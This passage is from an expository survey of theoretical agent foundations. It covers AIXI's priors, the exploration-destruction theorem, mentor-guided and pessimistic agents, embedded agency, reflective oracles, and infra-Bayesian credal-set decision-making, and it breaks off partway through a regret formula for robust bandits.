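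The policy π that AIXI keeps following can be very poor. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI also gets only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Agents that care only about the next reward avoid this problem, because possible losses of later reward don't affect their choices.

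Leike and Hutter's figures suggest that such priors would not be excluded by requiring that the universal machine behind them and a standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the standard one. The program that lets the standard machine imitate the dogmatic one mainly has to describe the standard machine, π and ε, so it is short if π is a simple policy. The requirement also depends on which machine counts as standard.

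AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing.

Their proof compares a policy π with any rival that chooses a different action after some history. One computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it cannot be at least as good as π in every environment. In a class this broad, every choice is right in some environment, so Pareto optimality cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones.

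### Curiosity and destruction

Asymptotic optimality does exclude some policies, but Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper shows that it is dangerous to aim for. Their No Heaven assumption is that no course of action in the true environment has a value that gets arbitrarily close to the maximum. Under this assumption, they prove that for any event and any strongly asymptotically optimal agent, with probability one, either the event happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to bring it about.

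The event could be the agent's own destruction. If destruction becomes inaccessible, the authors call the agent incapacitated, because an agent that can do much in the real world can normally also destroy itself. They compare this to mental hospitals, which know that even a pen gives a patient the means of self-harm. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose the agent gives up on some behaviour after trying it, say, five times, although it has endless further opportunities.
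2. Some computable environment agrees with everything seen so far but gives the maximum reward for ever after the sixth attempt.
3. The agent must be optimal in that environment too, so it cannot stop at five. The same reasoning applies to every other number, so it tries the behaviour infinitely often.
4. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, it will almost certainly be destroyed in the end.

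If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being fatal, the probability of surviving a thousand attempts is about one in 23,000. The No Heaven assumption matters in the third step because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward loses almost nothing by ignoring the possibility of heaven. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem allows one more outcome, in which the agent can still cause the event but the share of its time in which it has the opportunity shrinks towards zero.

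Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even if a heaven exists, so all three face the same outcome. They are still optimal, because a ruined agent counts as optimal if nothing it does can improve its situation.

One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. The author thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

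The theorem sets no time limit, so the disaster could be arbitrarily far away. It also does not apply to any machine anyone could build, since Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable policy is optimal in every computable environment. But the theorem's proof requires only the environments in which one more attempt leads to heaven, so a computable agent that is optimal over a smaller class would face the same problem if that class included them.

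A reader in an online discussion of the theorem objected that people don't need such exhaustive exploration. The theorem concerns an agent that does well in any possible universe, including universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader argued that we know the laws will not change tomorrow, so we can get the best results without testing whether they will.

The reply accepted that an optimal policy exists for the true environment and that someone could follow it. But people are only fairly sure that physics will stay the same, and under more realistic kinds of uncertainty they must choose between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. Slowing down science in areas where people fear a discovery might be catastrophic would be one way of choosing safety.

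The objection correctly identifies the assumption that causes the trouble. A designer may exclude worlds in which a sixth jump off a cliff leads to heaven, or give them so little weight that the agent ignores them. The agent can then stop jumping, but it loses its guarantee for those worlds. Excluding or discounting such worlds is harder for a designer who chose a broad class for fear that present physics is wrong. An untried experiment can be dangerous even if the laws never change, because they may always have contained something that nobody has tested.

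### Letting someone else explore

Children face the same problem. Cohen and colleagues remark that parents try to make their surroundings safe enough that a child exploring them may break an arm but not a neck. By the time children are independent, they should know which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

The agent Mentee lets a mentor choose the action when it explores, and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs. The mentor could be a person or an existing system that Mentee's designers trust. Mentee has beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy, and it is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor.

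Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's chance of deferring to the mentor shrinks to zero and that its value eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's. The proofs require the true environment and the mentor's policy to be in the classes Mentee considers, with positive prior weights. They also require priors with a finite amount of uncertainty and a horizon that does not keep growing.

The mentor doesn't have to be an expert or recognise danger in advance. A person might not see that a long, unfamiliar sequence of actions leads to disaster, and so might not veto it, but would be very unlikely to carry it out by chance.

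In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor. It also did better than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7 per cent of its steps.

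The result shows that the idea can work in a very favourable setting, where the mentor had perfect knowledge of the only danger. The theorems also protect Mentee only while it explores. When it acts on its own beliefs, a wrong generalisation can still lead it into a trap.

A narrower class of environments allows a stronger guarantee. Vanessa Kosoy studied environments with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and a mentor who always has some chance of choosing the best action. According to Cohen and colleagues, her agent's total regret is finite even if the environment contains traps. The agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take that action in that state. An agent cannot use this rule if its environment never returns to exactly the same state.

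### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also has a mentor, but is more cautious when it acts by itself. It ranks the environments in its class by their probability given the evidence so far, and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those environments. In theories that represent a partial hypothesis by a set of probability distributions, the agent also plans for the worst case.

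The agent defers to its mentor if the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than this worst case, or if the worst case is zero whatever the agent does. Each of the two doors gives zero reward in one of the environments, so if both environments are plausible enough to be in the set, the agent lets the mentor choose.

Like Mentee, the pessimistic agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. It also has a safety guarantee. Take any event *E* that has never happened, and let μ_E be an environment that is identical to the true one until *E* happens and then gives a reward of 0 for ever. With a probability of at least

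$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where *w*(μ_E) is the prior weight of that environment, the agent will never be the first to cause *E*. Its designers don't need to know what *E* is or be able to describe it.

The proof uses an environment μ_E of the same kind as in the dogmatic prior, which copies the world until the agent does something new and then punishes it forever. Until *E* happens, no evidence can distinguish μ_E from the truth, so μ_E stays in the set if β is high enough. The worst-case value of causing *E* is then zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. For AIXI, this kind of threat could enforce a useless policy. The pessimistic agent constantly faces such threats, but its mentor can show it which new actions are safe.

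As the class grows, the agent has to be more cautious to keep the same guarantee. If μ_E has a prior weight of one in a billion, a 99 per cent guarantee requires 1 − β to be no more than one in a hundred billion. The agent then has to take extremely improbable environments into account, so it can do very little without its mentor at first. A long initial period in which the mentor chooses every action can help, because it raises the weight of the true environment and of its variants.

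A pessimistic agent can still do better than copy its mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 1/2, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. But it is as wary of an unprecedented success as of an unprecedented disaster.

Cohen and Hutter's proof assumes that the true environment is in the class and always gives a reward above some positive minimum. The class must contain all environments that a program can run within certain limits of time and memory, and a program must be able to detect *E* within similar limits. No real computer could come close to doing the calculations for a class this large. If the real universe is outside the class, neither Mentee nor the pessimistic agent has a proven guarantee.

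Human mentors have also experienced only conditions that people have already survived. A sufficiently pessimistic agent could run a laboratory within the range of energies its mentors have used, but it would leave the first experiment beyond that range to the mentors.

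## Can the set include a universe that contains the agent itself?

In the environments described so far, the agent is outside the environment, where it does its thinking, sends in actions and gets back percepts. A real robot is made of the same kinds of atoms as everything it studies, so a class that contains the real universe has to contain a universe with the robot in it. This is difficult to arrange even if physics is computable.

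AIXI's class contains the environments that a program can compute, or at least approximate from below, but no program can compute AIXI's own choices. A universe affected by an AIXI's actions would therefore be uncomputable and missing from the class. *Embedded Agency* describes AIXI as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than its environments. Leike proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable, so no program can produce guesses that eventually settle on its actions. A program can do this for an agent whose expected reward is arbitrarily close to AIXI's.

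Making the agent computable does not ensure that the set includes a universe containing it. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) discusses AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs of up to *l* bits that run for up to *t* steps at a time. AIXItl needs about *t* × 2ˡ steps to try them all. If *l* is 100, that is about 10³⁰ times the limit for each program, so AIXItl cannot consider a program that works the way it does.

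### How much of itself can an agent hold?

MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, argues more generally that an agent cannot model its world in every detail, because that world includes the agent. Its model of itself would be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room to model the rest of the world.

One objection is that a structure can contain a complete copy of itself if it is repetitive enough. The philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England drawn on the ground in England. The map would have to show itself, including the smaller map on it, and so on forever. Atoms do not allow such endlessly fine detail, but computer programs manage something similar in a finite space. A quine is a program that prints its own text. The trick also works in English:

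Write the following twice, the second time in quotes: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotes:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction. In the comments on Bensinger's post, a reader with the username cousin_it noted that any sufficiently powerful language can express statements about itself. Another reader replied that data referring to itself is not the same as a machine that can find itself in a universe it is modelling.

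The objection shows that an agent can hold its own complete program. But the agent's memory also holds data, which it generally cannot compress enough to make room for a second copy. The agent also cannot make a decision by completely simulating itself. Suppose it chooses an action in *n* steps by simulating all *n* steps and then reading off the answer. If each simulated step takes at least one real step, the choice takes at least *n* + 1 steps, which contradicts the assumption that it takes *n*.

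Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than its world might know the exact laws and starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only roughly. The agent's list would then include the true universe as a short program. But if the agent can't calculate how probable that program makes each observation, it can't tell how much weight to give the program. Realizability would hold but wouldn't help the agent learn. Logical induction handles this kind of uncertainty, but without Bayes' rule.

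### The anvil problem

The standard model also assumes that only percepts and actions pass between the agent and the world. Bensinger calls this a Cartesian barrier, after René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the body. In his post, a character named Rob B argues about it with Xia, an imaginary defender of AIXI.

Rob B grants that AIXI could learn a lot about the machine it runs on. But AIXI's equation assumes it will always choose its future actions by updating on its memories and picking the best option. AIXI has no hypothesis in which an anvil falls on the machine and changes how it chooses. It might expect smashing a dirty camera to let it see more clearly.

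Xia suggests several repairs:

| Xia's repair | Rob B's objection |
|---|---|
| Add a sensor that reads AIXI's own transistors | AIXI would predict the readings, but not that a change in the transistors could change its reasoning |
| Punish AIXI a little whenever it gets near a danger | It would learn what its programmers fear, and expect no punishment when they are away |
| Delete hypotheses in which rewards continue after signs of imminent death | Somebody would have to list everything a camera might show just before the end |
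| Start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed | The false belief could distort its other beliefs, or disappear once AIXI tested it |

Rob Bensinger goes too far in claiming that AIXI completely rules out its own death. AIXI's class of environments includes the defective ones needed to build the universal mixture, and in some of those the percepts can stop. Bensinger replied to a similar point in the comments that a program that halts describes the end of everything, including AIXI, rather than a world that continues without it.

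A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* objected that AIXI's class already includes, by definition, any better way of reasoning about oneself that is a computer program. That is true, but AIXI uses these programs only to predict percepts. It would still choose its actions with its own equation, even if one of the programs described a wiser agent.

The reader itaibn0 had a stronger objection. Suppose one AIXI runs on machines in several cities, and the machines share their data. Whenever somebody destroys a machine, AIXI can no longer see or act in that city, so it could reasonably infer what would happen if it lost all the machines. This seems right for damage that removes one set of sensors and motors at a time. But itaibn0 set aside damage to the cables between the machines, which would split the agent into several and is closer to what Rob B had in mind.

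Another reader, Cyan, pointed out that people are not born understanding anvils either, and that Cyan's own children would have been maimed or killed by this kind of mistake without constant supervision. Bensinger agreed that his criticism would fail if AIXI could grow out of the mistake as children do. Nobody in the discussion proved whether it could.

### When the world runs the agent

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the barrier between agent and environment in two stages. The first stage moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines what the program actually becomes. Such an agent can in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or faster code. But an environment that can read the agent's code can also give that agent lower rewards than others. For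 every agent, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent can match all the others in every environment, even in the long run.

At this stage, a separate machine with unlimited power still runs the program. In the second stage, the environment runs it too. Let πₜ be everything inside the agent at step *t*, both code and memory. The value of a history is then

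$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

where ρ is an estimate of how the world changes the agent's contents from one step to the next, *u* measures how good the history is, and γₜ is the weight given to step *t*. The best agent is the initial program π₁, up to some maximum length, with the highest value.

The formula has no separate symbol for an action. Once the programmers, who are also part of the world, have written π₁, everything else follows from the world's laws. In Orseau and Ring's example from the Game of Life, an agent starts as a square of cells, and its score is 1 for as long as a pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders arrive from outside and can destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to avoid them. The heart may drift out of the original square, and eventually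 there may be no clear line between the agent and its surroundings.

This describes a physical agent's situation accurately, but gives little guidance on how to build one. Demski and Garrabrant object that the formula relies on a super-intelligent designer who thinks about the universe from outside and then places an agent in it. The designer also needs ρ, for which Orseau and Ring suggest a universal mixture weighted by everything people already know, so the designer still has to decide which universes to include. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

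### Two players who learn about each other

A similar problem arises if the world contains another learner, even when nothing damages the agent. Anna and Ben repeatedly play a game in which each secretly chooses heads or tails. Anna wins if the choices match, and Ben wins if they differ. Each believes that the other is tossing a coin whose bias is fixed but could be anything. When undecided, each chooses heads.

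Anna therefore picks whichever side Ben has shown more often, and Ben picks the opposite of Anna's more frequent side. Ben plays 1 head, then 5 tails, 9 heads, 13 tails and so on, while Anna plays 3 heads, 7 tails, 11 heads and so on. No coin would produce such simple patterns, but the proportion of heads approaches one half for both players, so each becomes more and more confident that the other is tossing a fair coin.

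Suppose Ben now gives some prior weight to the true hypothesis that Anna copies his more frequent side. He soon predicts her every move and wins every round. Anna's class doesn't contain Ben's new policy, so she adds it. Once she has learned it, she chooses differently and starts to win, so Ben's class no longer contains her real policy.

In game theory, a prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what the other players actually do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game whose priors have a grain of truth eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own policy. In Anna and Ben's game, the equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin.

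Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain that the condition is hard to meet because adding a missing policy to one player's class changes that player's best policy, which may then be missing from the other player's class. The players need a class large enough to contain the best policies of agents who use that same class. The computable policies do not form such a class, because the best reply to a mixture of all of them is generally uncomputable, so if two AIXIs played against each other, neither would have the other in its class.

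According to MIRI, this makes realizability harder to assume in games than in ordinary learning. In ordinary learning the assumption may be unrealistic, but it is usually at least consistent, whereas with other agents it can contradict itself. For example, if you are mapping a road that a construction team is still building, and the team will look at your map and build the road somewhere else, no map you draw can be right.

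### An oracle that is allowed to toss a coin

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as which ordinary programs halt. It usually cannot answer the same question about programs that consult it. That requires a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation, and so on without end. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described reflective oracles, which can answer questions about machines that use the same oracle.

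The machines can toss coins and consult the oracle. Each question names a machine *M* and a number *p*, and asks whether *M* outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The oracle follows these rules:

1. If *M* outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*, answer yes.
2. If *M* outputs 0 with a probability greater than 1 − *p*, answer no.
3. Otherwise, answer yes or no at random, with whatever probability keeps all the answers consistent.

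To see why the randomness matters, suppose that *M* implements the diagonal argument by querying the oracle about whether *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then doing the opposite. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, *M* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If 1 − *q* were above one half, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, but then *M* would never output 1. If it were below one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time, but then *M* would always output 1. The only consistent value is *q* = 1/2, where *M* outputs 1 exactly half the time and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some oracle satisfies the rules for all machines at once.

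An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions whose expected rewards, *A* and *B*, lie between 0 and 1. It describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{A - B}{2}$$

and asks whether this is greater than one half. If *A* is 0.6 and *B* is 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first action. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which costs the agent nothing. Heads and tails are equally good for Anna when Ben tosses a fair coin, so the oracle can supply the coin toss that the equilibrium requires.

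The agent's whole policy is therefore a machine that uses the oracle, and another agent can include it in a class of such machines. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this to solve the grain of truth problem. As Leike reports in his thesis, they constructed a large limit-computable class with a grain of truth. They also proved that agents using Thompson sampling over the class come to play approximate Nash equilibria in any computable world they share, even if they don't initially know its rules.

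Wyeth and Hutter consider it a major advantage that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, because this suggests an algorithm that improves the longer it runs, which is more than anyone has shown for AIXI. But the algorithm does not indicate when a guess is final, so a player who has a minute to move may have to use a wrong answer. The theorem also does not cover two players whose approximations have reached different stages, and it assumes that all players share one oracle, although many different oracles satisfy the rules.

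MIRI notes that machines with a reflective oracle are more powerful than ordinary programs that toss coins, so no physical device in a computable universe could be such an oracle. The theory also gives agents unlimited computing power, so they know every consequence of their beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter think it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own reasoning. The agents still exchange only actions and percepts with their shared world, so nothing in that world can destroy them.

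### Agents that predict their own actions

The most direct way to put AIXI into its world is to treat its actions as more data to explain. Wyeth and Hutter studied this kind of agent, called joint AIXI. It applies the universal mixture to the whole history of actions and percepts, whereas ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only the percepts. An action can then be evidence about the world, because it favours the hypotheses that predicted it.

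Their main negative result concerns the simplest environment they could define, whose rule a person would spot almost at once: the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number back as its reward. They prove that for some endless sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the rewards as a whole falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture does better, always giving them at least some fixed positive probability.

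The failure comes from the probability that the defective environments leave unassigned, which recurs after certain actions. If the agent rescales the probabilities of the possible next percepts so that they add up to one, it does learn every deterministic computable environment. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

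Joint AIXI chooses its actions by a process outside its own class, so realizability fails even in a computable world. The negative result therefore has to rely on a worst-case assumption about those actions. It may be too pessimistic, because joint AIXI might never choose the sequence of actions that causes the problem. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in ordinary environments.

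Meulemans and colleagues require each hypothesis in the class to be a "universe" that includes the agent and gives probabilities for both its percepts and its actions. An agent that predicts its own actions can at least consider that an accident might change how it behaves later. If the true universe is in the class, the agent's predictions converge to the correct ones even when other agents are also learning.

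Such an agent can use its own choice to predict what a similar agent will do. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability *q* expects 3*q* from cooperating and 5 − 4*q* from defecting. It will cooperate if *q* is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If the other player is an exact copy, *q* is 1.

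Many decision theorists reject this reasoning. They argue that one player's choice does not cause the other's, and that defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent inside the world should take similarities between agents into account. They also prove that a prior favouring short programs accounts for such similarities by itself, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

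To provide the grain of truth, they define the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can predict universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor. Its class includes all computable universes. They prove that the inductor exists and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles, but the proof does not provide a practical way to make predictions. They also prove that agents with a grain of truth come to act nearly optimally according to their own beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong about how closely other agents resemble them, so reaching an equilibrium based on the real similarities requires further conditions.

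### An agent that is always smaller than its world

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts with the world and puts a finite agent inside it. The world must be able to run any program, and the same local rule must apply everywhere. The Game of Life meets both conditions. A cell's next state depends only on the cell and its eight neighbours, so influence travels at most one cell per step. If an agent occupies a square 101 cells wide, nothing outside it can affect the middle cell for 50 steps.

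They prove that if the world can affect the agent's internal state only through its inputs, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent in a world it only partly observes. The usual boundary therefore exists when this condition holds, but a glider arriving from an unexpected side would violate it. They also prove that a finite agent of this kind cannot produce every possible pattern of behaviour.

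An agent that can never hold the whole world may do better to keep adapting than to look for one final model. Lewandowski and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call interactivity:

$$I = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

Here *K* is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's future inputs and outputs, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them. In the second term, that program can also read the past inputs and outputs. An agent scores low if it repeats one action forever, because its future is simple, or if it acts at random, because its past does not help to predict its future.

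Because *K* is uncomputable, the experiments used prediction errors instead. An agent that tries to maximise this version of the score does worse if it stops learning, and is always limited by its capacity. Deep linear networks maintained their scores and improved considerably with more layers, while the scores of standard nonlinear networks collapsed.

The experiments had no outside world, because the agent observed only its own actions. The theorem about learning also depends on the chosen score, which rewards an agent for continuing to change. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent with high interactivity could also learn other goals.

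### Physics without a privileged observer

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel took a different approach in 2021 with infra-Bayesian physicalism. In AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that infra-Bayesianism is a theory for analysing learning without assuming that the environment is in the agent's hypothesis class. It replaces a single probability distribution with a credal set, which is a set of distributions that can leave some questions about the environment unanswered.

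Each hypothesis in this theory consists of a set of possible physical states and a joint belief about those states and the outputs of programs, including the agent's own program. Different hypotheses can use different kinds of physical state, such as atoms in one and quantum fields in another. The hypotheses do not describe a stream of percepts, and none gives an observer a special place in the laws.

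The agent still has to find itself in the world a hypothesis describes. Kosoy and Appel handle this with a calculation called the bridge transform, which determines which programs the physical universe is running. Roughly, the universe is running a program if a different output from that program would have meant a different physical state.

Suppose a lamp has a 90 per cent chance of being on if a certain program outputs 1, and a 10 per cent chance if it outputs 0. If the hypothesis leaves the output completely open, the bridge transform gives a probability of at most 20 per cent that the universe is not running the program. If the lamp had the same chance of being on in both cases, it would provide no evidence that the program was running. The agent locates itself by working out which inputs the universe runs the agent's program on.

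The theory needs credal sets because an agent that was certain of a program's output could not meaningfully ask how the world would differ if the output were different. The agent also has to leave its future choices open in order to compare them.

Describing the world from outside also changes which strange hypotheses seem likely. For an agent like AIXI, "every pixel goes black" is a very simple event, so the agent gives noticeable weight to worlds whose laws change when that happens. In physical terms, the event is someone throwing a towel over a camera, and a law that referred to towels and cameras would be extremely complicated. A prior that favours simple physical hypotheses therefore gives such a change in the laws much less weight.

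Kosoy and Appel have worked out the mathematics mainly for finite sets of programs and physical states, and their original paper does not prove a limit on how much reward the agent loses while learning. The bridge transform can show with certainty that the universe is running a given program, but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the physics might reveal that it is.

The objection Kosoy considers strongest follows from this one-sidedness. Under the theory, an agent can never prefer that a universe run fewer programs, other things being equal. Suppose an agent cares only about whether it wakes up in a red room or a green one. Waking up in neither must be the worst outcome, and having a copy in each room must be the best, even if the red room is a torture chamber. Yet people can easily imagine a life worse than no life. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists,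 or that people who would prefer death to a terrible life are in effect inclined to believe that death is not the end. When a reader asked how the theory could describe human preferences, Kosoy said she did not know.

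## Can an agent learn from hypotheses that describe only part of the world?

A designer who doubts present physics can hardly be sure of any complete description of the world, but can be much surer of a statement about a few of its features. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory on which Kosoy and Appel's physicalism rests, requires only that the agent's class of hypotheses contain a true partial hypothesis, which constrains some features of the world and leaves the rest open.

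### A rule for every second bit

In her AXRP interview, Kosoy discusses an infinite sequence of bits in which the agent has hypotheses about the even-numbered bits and knows nothing about the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian learner has to assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits too. It could treat them as tosses of a fair coin, but Kosoy warns that a wrong guess about them can stop the learner from ever predicting the even-numbered bits correctly.

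A learner with two hypotheses is enough to show this:

| | Chance that an even bit is 1 | Chance that an odd bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 70% | 50% |
| Hypothesis B | 50% | 80% |
| Real world | 70% | 100% |

Hypothesis A has exactly the right rule for the even bits, and each even bit shifts the odds towards A by a factor of about 1.09 on average. But each odd bit shifts the odds towards B by a factor of 1.6. After 100 bits of each kind, the odds in favour of B are typically far more than a trillion to one, and the learner predicts the even bits no better than a coin toss.

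A learner with separate hypotheses for even and odd bits would avoid the mistake, but its designer would have to know in advance where to divide the world. The Solomonoff-Levin mixture doesn't need this information if its predictions are rescaled to add up to one. It then eventually learns any computable rule that fixes the even bits, whatever the odd bits do, though it can fail without the rescaling.

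A partial hypothesis applies the 70 per cent rule to the even bits and allows any pattern in the odd ones, so the odd bits are not evidence for or against it.

### Newton with a margin of error

The same device can turn a false theory into a true hypothesis. For example, a hypothesis could state that the momentum of any body slower than a thousandth of the speed of light is within one part in a million of *mv*, and make no claim about faster bodies. This is true in a relativistic world, where the difference at those speeds is no more than half a part in a million. Approximate claims about a limited range of cases usually survive a change of theory.

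An astronomer in 1859 could have believed that every planet's perihelion moves at the Newtonian rate to within 50 arcseconds a century. That belief was true and gave no reason to look for Vulcan. But the astronomer would have needed a reason to choose 50 rather than 10, and before Le Verrier's work on Mercury, a margin of 10 might have looked generous.

A hypothesis with a wider margin is more likely to be true but less useful. To say how much less useful it is, we need a way to make decisions with a hypothesis that doesn't give definite probabilities.

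### Deciding with a set of probabilities

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that it includes every weighted average of its members, and "closed" that it includes its own boundary. A partial hypothesis corresponds to the credal set of all distributions that satisfy its constraints. If κ is the set and *r*(*a*) the reward for an action *a*, the agent chooses the action with the best worst case:

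$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \min_{P \in \kappa} \; \mathbb{E}_P[r(a)]$$

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox, a puzzle about how people bet. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. For each urn, people usually value a bet on red as highly as a bet on black, but they value both bets less for the urn with unknown proportions. No Bayesian prior explains this. Under any prior, if each bet pays 100 dollars, the values of the red and black bets on the same urn must add up to 100 dollars, so they cannot both be below 50.

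Suppose the agent believes only that the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is between 40 and 60 per cent. That interval is its credal set. At a price of 45 dollars per bet, its expected profits are:

| Decision | If red has a 40% chance | If red has a 60% chance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | −5 | 15 | −5 |
| Bet on black | 15 | −5 | −5 |
| Do not bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin to choose the colour | 5 | 5 | 5 |

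The agent turns down both bets but accepts the coin toss, which earns 5 dollars on average whatever the urn contains. A Bayesian agent never gains by choosing at random in this way.

If the true distribution is in the credal set, the agent's expected reward is at least the worst-case value of the action it chose, because that value is the minimum over every distribution in the set. This holds whichever member is the true one, even if the agent could never find out which. But the agent isn't guaranteed good predictions or the best possible reward. If red really has a 60 per cent chance, betting on red would have earned 15 dollars on average, and the agent settles for 5. If the true distribution is outside the set, the agent has no such guarantee.

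An agent that plans over several steps may have reason to abandon its plan partway through. Once the coin has come down in favour of red, the agent faces a plain bet on red, with a worst case of −5 dollars, and if it simply recalculated, it would back out. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this with an update rule. For each distribution in the set, the agent records the reward it would have expected if the coin had landed the other way. Counting both sides of the coin, sticking to the plan is worth 5 dollars under every distribution, while backing out whenever the coin favours red is worth −2.50 dollars in the worst case, so the agent sticks to the plan. Kosoy told AXRP that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule in different mathematical terms.

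### Why not compete with the best policy?

Predictors have agnostic guarantees. A guarantee of this kind for an agent would ensure that it does nearly as well as the best policy in some reference set, in any environment. This might remove the need for hypotheses about the world.

Guarantees of this kind are hard to obtain because an agent, unlike a predictor, can't score every candidate at every step. With 1,000 experts, the bound on a predictor's extra loss, or regret, over 10,000 steps was about 186. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that when an agent chooses among policies and sees only the results of its own choices, regret grows with the square root of the number of policies. Leaving out constants, the bound over 10,000 steps is about 3,200 for 1,000 policies and 100,000 for a million policies. The second figure is ten times the most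 the agent could lose.

Long tasks make this worse. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after one particular sequence of 30 left or right turns. There are about a billion such sequences, and trying one reveals almost nothing about the others.

*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) gives a partial answer to when learning is still possible, based on the spanning capacity of a set of policies, which is roughly the number of different situations and actions those policies can reach between them. If the learner has a simulator that it can restart from any situation, a small spanning capacity is both necessary and sufficient for learning from a reasonable number of samples. A learner that must start every episode from the beginning may need far more samples, even if the spanning capacity is small.

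Another approach accepts extra regret proportional to the distance between the true environment and the nearest one in the class. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, object that such results typically require an approximation that is good in every state, while realistic approximations, such as Newtonian mechanics, break down outside certain regions.

### A game against whatever the hypothesis leaves open

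Kosoy's 2024 thesis combines partial hypotheses with learning in the simplest setting that has actions. In a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions and receives a reward, and no choice changes which actions are available later. Kosoy called her version imprecise bandits, and later papers call them robust bandits. The game works like this:

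1. An imaginary adversary picks a true hypothesis *h*\* from a class that the learner knows. The learner doesn't know which hypothesis it is.
2. In each round, the learner chooses an action *x*.
3. The adversary picks any distribution that *h*\* allows for that action. It may take everything that has happened so far into account.
4. The learner sees an outcome *y* from that distribution and receives the reward *r*(*x*, *y*).

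After *T* rounds, the learner's regret is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\Big], \qquad V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)]$$

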